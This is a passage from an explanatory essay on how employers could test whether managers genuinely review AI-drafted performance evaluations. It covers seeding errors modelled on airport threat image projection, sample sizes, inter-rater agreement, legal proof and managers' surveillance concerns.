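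The airport also sent people through with real prohibited items in 1,184 covert tests, and screeners found 79% of them. Screeners who caught more of the projected threats also did better in these tests, with the odds of passing rising by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in hit rate. However, the hit rate was higher for projected threats than for real objects, so the share of seeded errors that an employer's reviewers catch probably somewhat overstates the share of real errors they catch.

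Part of the gap may come from unconvincing fakes. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. About 34% looked wrong in some way, such as when a gun appeared to pass through another object or lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. This was much more common with loose items in a tray (65%) than with bags (8%). Riz à Porta and colleagues worried that screeners might learn to look for signs of a fake instead of weapons. Managers could likewise learn to spot planted sentences if every one differs slightly in style from the model's own writing, so it is safest to create them by making small changes to sentences the model has already written.

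The airport had no usable false alarm rate because its system recorded only the total number of rejected bags. Screeners reject many bags for good reasons unrelated to weapons, such as large bottles of liquid. An employer that counts every edit as an objection to the draft would have the same problem.

### How many seeds an employer needs

Suppose 40 managers each receive one draft seeded with a fault, and 12 of them correct it. The detection rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. The employer can't tell whether its managers catch a fifth of such faults or two fifths, but it can be fairly sure they don't catch most of them. If 400 seeded drafts gave the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 26% to 35%.

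Comparing two ways of working takes more seeds. If recording a judgement before reading the draft raised the detection rate from 30% to 50%, an employer would need about 93 seeds in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A large bank could manage this in one review season, but a company with 15 managers could not. A supplier could pool tests across its smaller customers if they agreed to share the results.

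The figures are much less useful for judging one manager. Buser and colleagues measured reliability by splitting each screener's tests into two halves and comparing the scores. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variance in scores reflected real differences between screeners, took about 100 tests per screener. They recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person, and that took 214 tests on average. Both numbers rose as screeners improved, because nearly everyone was catching about nine threats in ten and their scores no longer told them apart.

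The numbers for managers would differ, but not by enough to make individual scores reliable. A manager with twelve direct reports and a seeded fault in one of every ten drafts would see about one such fault a year, so seeing 100 would take more than 80 years. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends aggregated data and a large set of representative threats. An employer should report its results by department or type of fault, and should not count a single missed fault in a manager's own review.

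### Judgements with no right answer

A seeded error needs a correct version to compare it with, and a judgement such as "lacks ownership" may not have one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses an example of this problem from Langer, Baum and Schlicker. A hiring tool's supplier promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool then invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the supplier's test, yet the person overseeing the tool may reasonably judge that the selection was fair. Anyone scoring that judgement as correct or incorrect would first have to decide what fairness requires.

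For such judgements, an employer can instead compare two managers' ratings of the same worker. It takes a random sample of signed reviews and gives the evidence record for each to a second manager who knows the job. The second manager rates the worker without seeing the draft, the signed review or the first manager's rating, and the employer then measures how often the two managers agree.

Raw agreement can mislead because most ratings are in the middle. Suppose both managers give 60% of workers "meets expectations", 30% a higher rating and 10% a lower one. If they assigned these ratings at random, they would still agree 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Statisticians therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieve. If the two managers agree on 64 of 100 workers, kappa is (64 − 46) / (100 − 46), or about 0.33.

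Managers disagree about workers even without software, so a low kappa does not show that the draft misled anyone. The employer needs a comparison group of managers, ideally chosen at random, who rate their staff before seeing a draft. If this group agrees with the blind second rating clearly more often than managers who read the draft first do, the drafts are probably pulling judgements away from the evidence. Comparing the two groups' average ratings would also show whether the drafts make reviews kinder or harsher.

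This method depends on the quality of the evidence record. A second manager who sees only the project tracker will also find three missed deadlines in the engineer's year, so both managers will make the same mistake. The second manager also lacks the line manager's twelve months of working with the engineer, so some disagreement will reflect the line manager's legitimate knowledge. Letting the worker add to the record beforehand would help.

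Producing 40 second ratings would take about 133 hours if the second manager wrote a full review for each, based on the earlier estimate of 200 minutes for a longer review without AI. An employer would therefore ask only for a rating and short reasons.

### Proving it in a dispute

In a data protection dispute, the employer bears the burden of proof, as Uber did in Amsterdam. But the employer also makes the first assessment. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) tells organisations to work out for themselves whether a decision is significant and solely automated, and warns that those that misidentify the decision can easily misjudge the human involvement too.

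Laux and Ruschemeier explain why a worker who challenges the review would struggle to prove that the manager deferred to the draft. A single decision rarely establishes this automation bias, because a manager who approved a bad draft may have been tired or may have agreed with it. Psychologists detect the bias by comparing many decisions, usually in experiments, and re-enacting an employer's review process for a court case would probably cost too much. A court would also need to know what an unbiased manager would have decided, which may be unknowable for a promotion.

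Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert testimony about the conditions of review. An expert could examine what the employer told managers about automation bias and look for implausibly fast approvals. In the support engineer's case, the expert might establish that the manager had twelve drafts due on one afternoon and never opened the client's emails. That evidence would be persuasive, but the expert would still be inferring what the manager was thinking.

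Seeded tests would let the court consider many decisions instead of one. If managers corrected only 12 of 40 planted errors, their employer would struggle to argue that their approval reliably protects workers. The result would not prove that the engineer's own manager missed anything, since that manager could be one of those who corrected the errors. Likewise, an employer could not use a good result to defend a particular review that nobody read.

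Employers have a reason not to test how well their managers review drafts, because the results may become evidence against them and they can still cite the managers' signatures as evidence of review without any test. Voluntary testing will therefore appeal most to employers that expect to do well. Courts and regulators could reduce this problem by treating the absence of any test as a weakness in the employer's proof.

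### Which logs outsiders could get

A worker can probably get the unedited draft through the right of access. Comparing it with the signed review would show what the manager changed. Logs of how long the manager spent on the review are harder to get, because they are also information about the manager.

National law and negotiated agreements determine what a works council can see. German works councils, for example, have a say over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This could cover both the drafting tool and a scheme for testing managers. A council would probably learn more from pooled detection rates than from thousands of time stamps, and these rates need not identify any manager or worker.

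A data protection authority has the strongest powers, since under the GDPR it can audit a company and order it to hand over information. It could compare drafts, edits and approval times across every manager in the company. But an authority has limited staff and often acts only after complaints, as in the Uber case.

A regulator cannot obtain a log that the employer never kept. The AI Act's record-keeping duties should help with high-risk tools from December 2027, though someone would still have to test whether the logged approvals were sound.

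### Testing before use

Some critics, including Green, want proof that human oversight works before an employer or public body starts using a system. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, called for mandatory randomised controlled trials of human oversight in high-risk uses. The article said that if a trial found that people could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should deploy the system in that form. The final text of Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, but it does not require a trial to prove that they can.

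*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of checking compliance. An auditor can use a checklist to ask whether the reviewer has had training, knows about over-reliance and can stop the system. Alternatively, in an empirical test, reviewers work with the system for a set time while researchers measure whether they find and override bad output. Checklists are easy to use, but an employer can pass one even if its reviewers catch nothing. Empirical tests measure directly whether reviewers catch bad output, but they require specialists, and their results may not carry over to another workplace or to the next version of the model.

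Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest using an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt. This seems sensible for drafted evaluations, because a checklist can quickly show that an employer's managers cannot open the records, without anyone having to plant errors. Laux and Ruschemeier also think that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies will impose the cost on every high-risk system. They would settle for technical standards that refer to current research, possibly with a checklist that psychologists have verified.

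A test before purchase would also need repeating, because a detection rate that the supplier measured with last year's model and attentive volunteers is weak evidence of how well tired managers will catch errors in December. The supplier could test the interface before selling it, and the employer could later test its own managers with seeded errors.

Airports and their regulators run such tests on screeners, and the US Transportation Security Administration's *Threat Image Projection* describes them as routine. The Dutch data protection authority tells organisations that make automated decisions about people to consider planting misleading output. The accounts of drafting tools at Citi, JPMorgan and BCG discussed earlier mention no seeded errors or blind second ratings. Other employers may use them without publishing the results.

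### The managers' objection

Managers are employees too, and could fairly object that these checks monitor them much as drafted evaluations already monitor their staff. A system that records their reading time, counts their edits and secretly shows them false statements could make an unpleasant task worse, and some would respond by signing defensively or by writing their reviews in a private chatbot. Airport screeners can face consequences under such a scheme. The EU requires extra training for those whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

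The objection to surveillance is strongest against continuous logging of individual managers, which is also the weakest evidence of real review. Testing whether managers catch errors planted in drafts requires much less surveillance, because the employer only needs to know whether somebody corrected one sentence in one draft, not record keystrokes or time every page. It can delete the manager's name after adding the result to the total.

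Managers decide other people's pay and careers, so workers have a reasonable claim to know whether the managers' review works. An employer that tests managers by planting errors in drafts could make the tests fairer by agreeing the rules with managers' representatives, counting the time the tests take as work, and publishing the pooled results to managers and staff. If the detection rate is poor, the employer should look first at managers' workload and at what the tool shows them. For example, if a bank's managers miss 28 of 40 planted errors, reprimanding those who missed them is unlikely to fix the problem.
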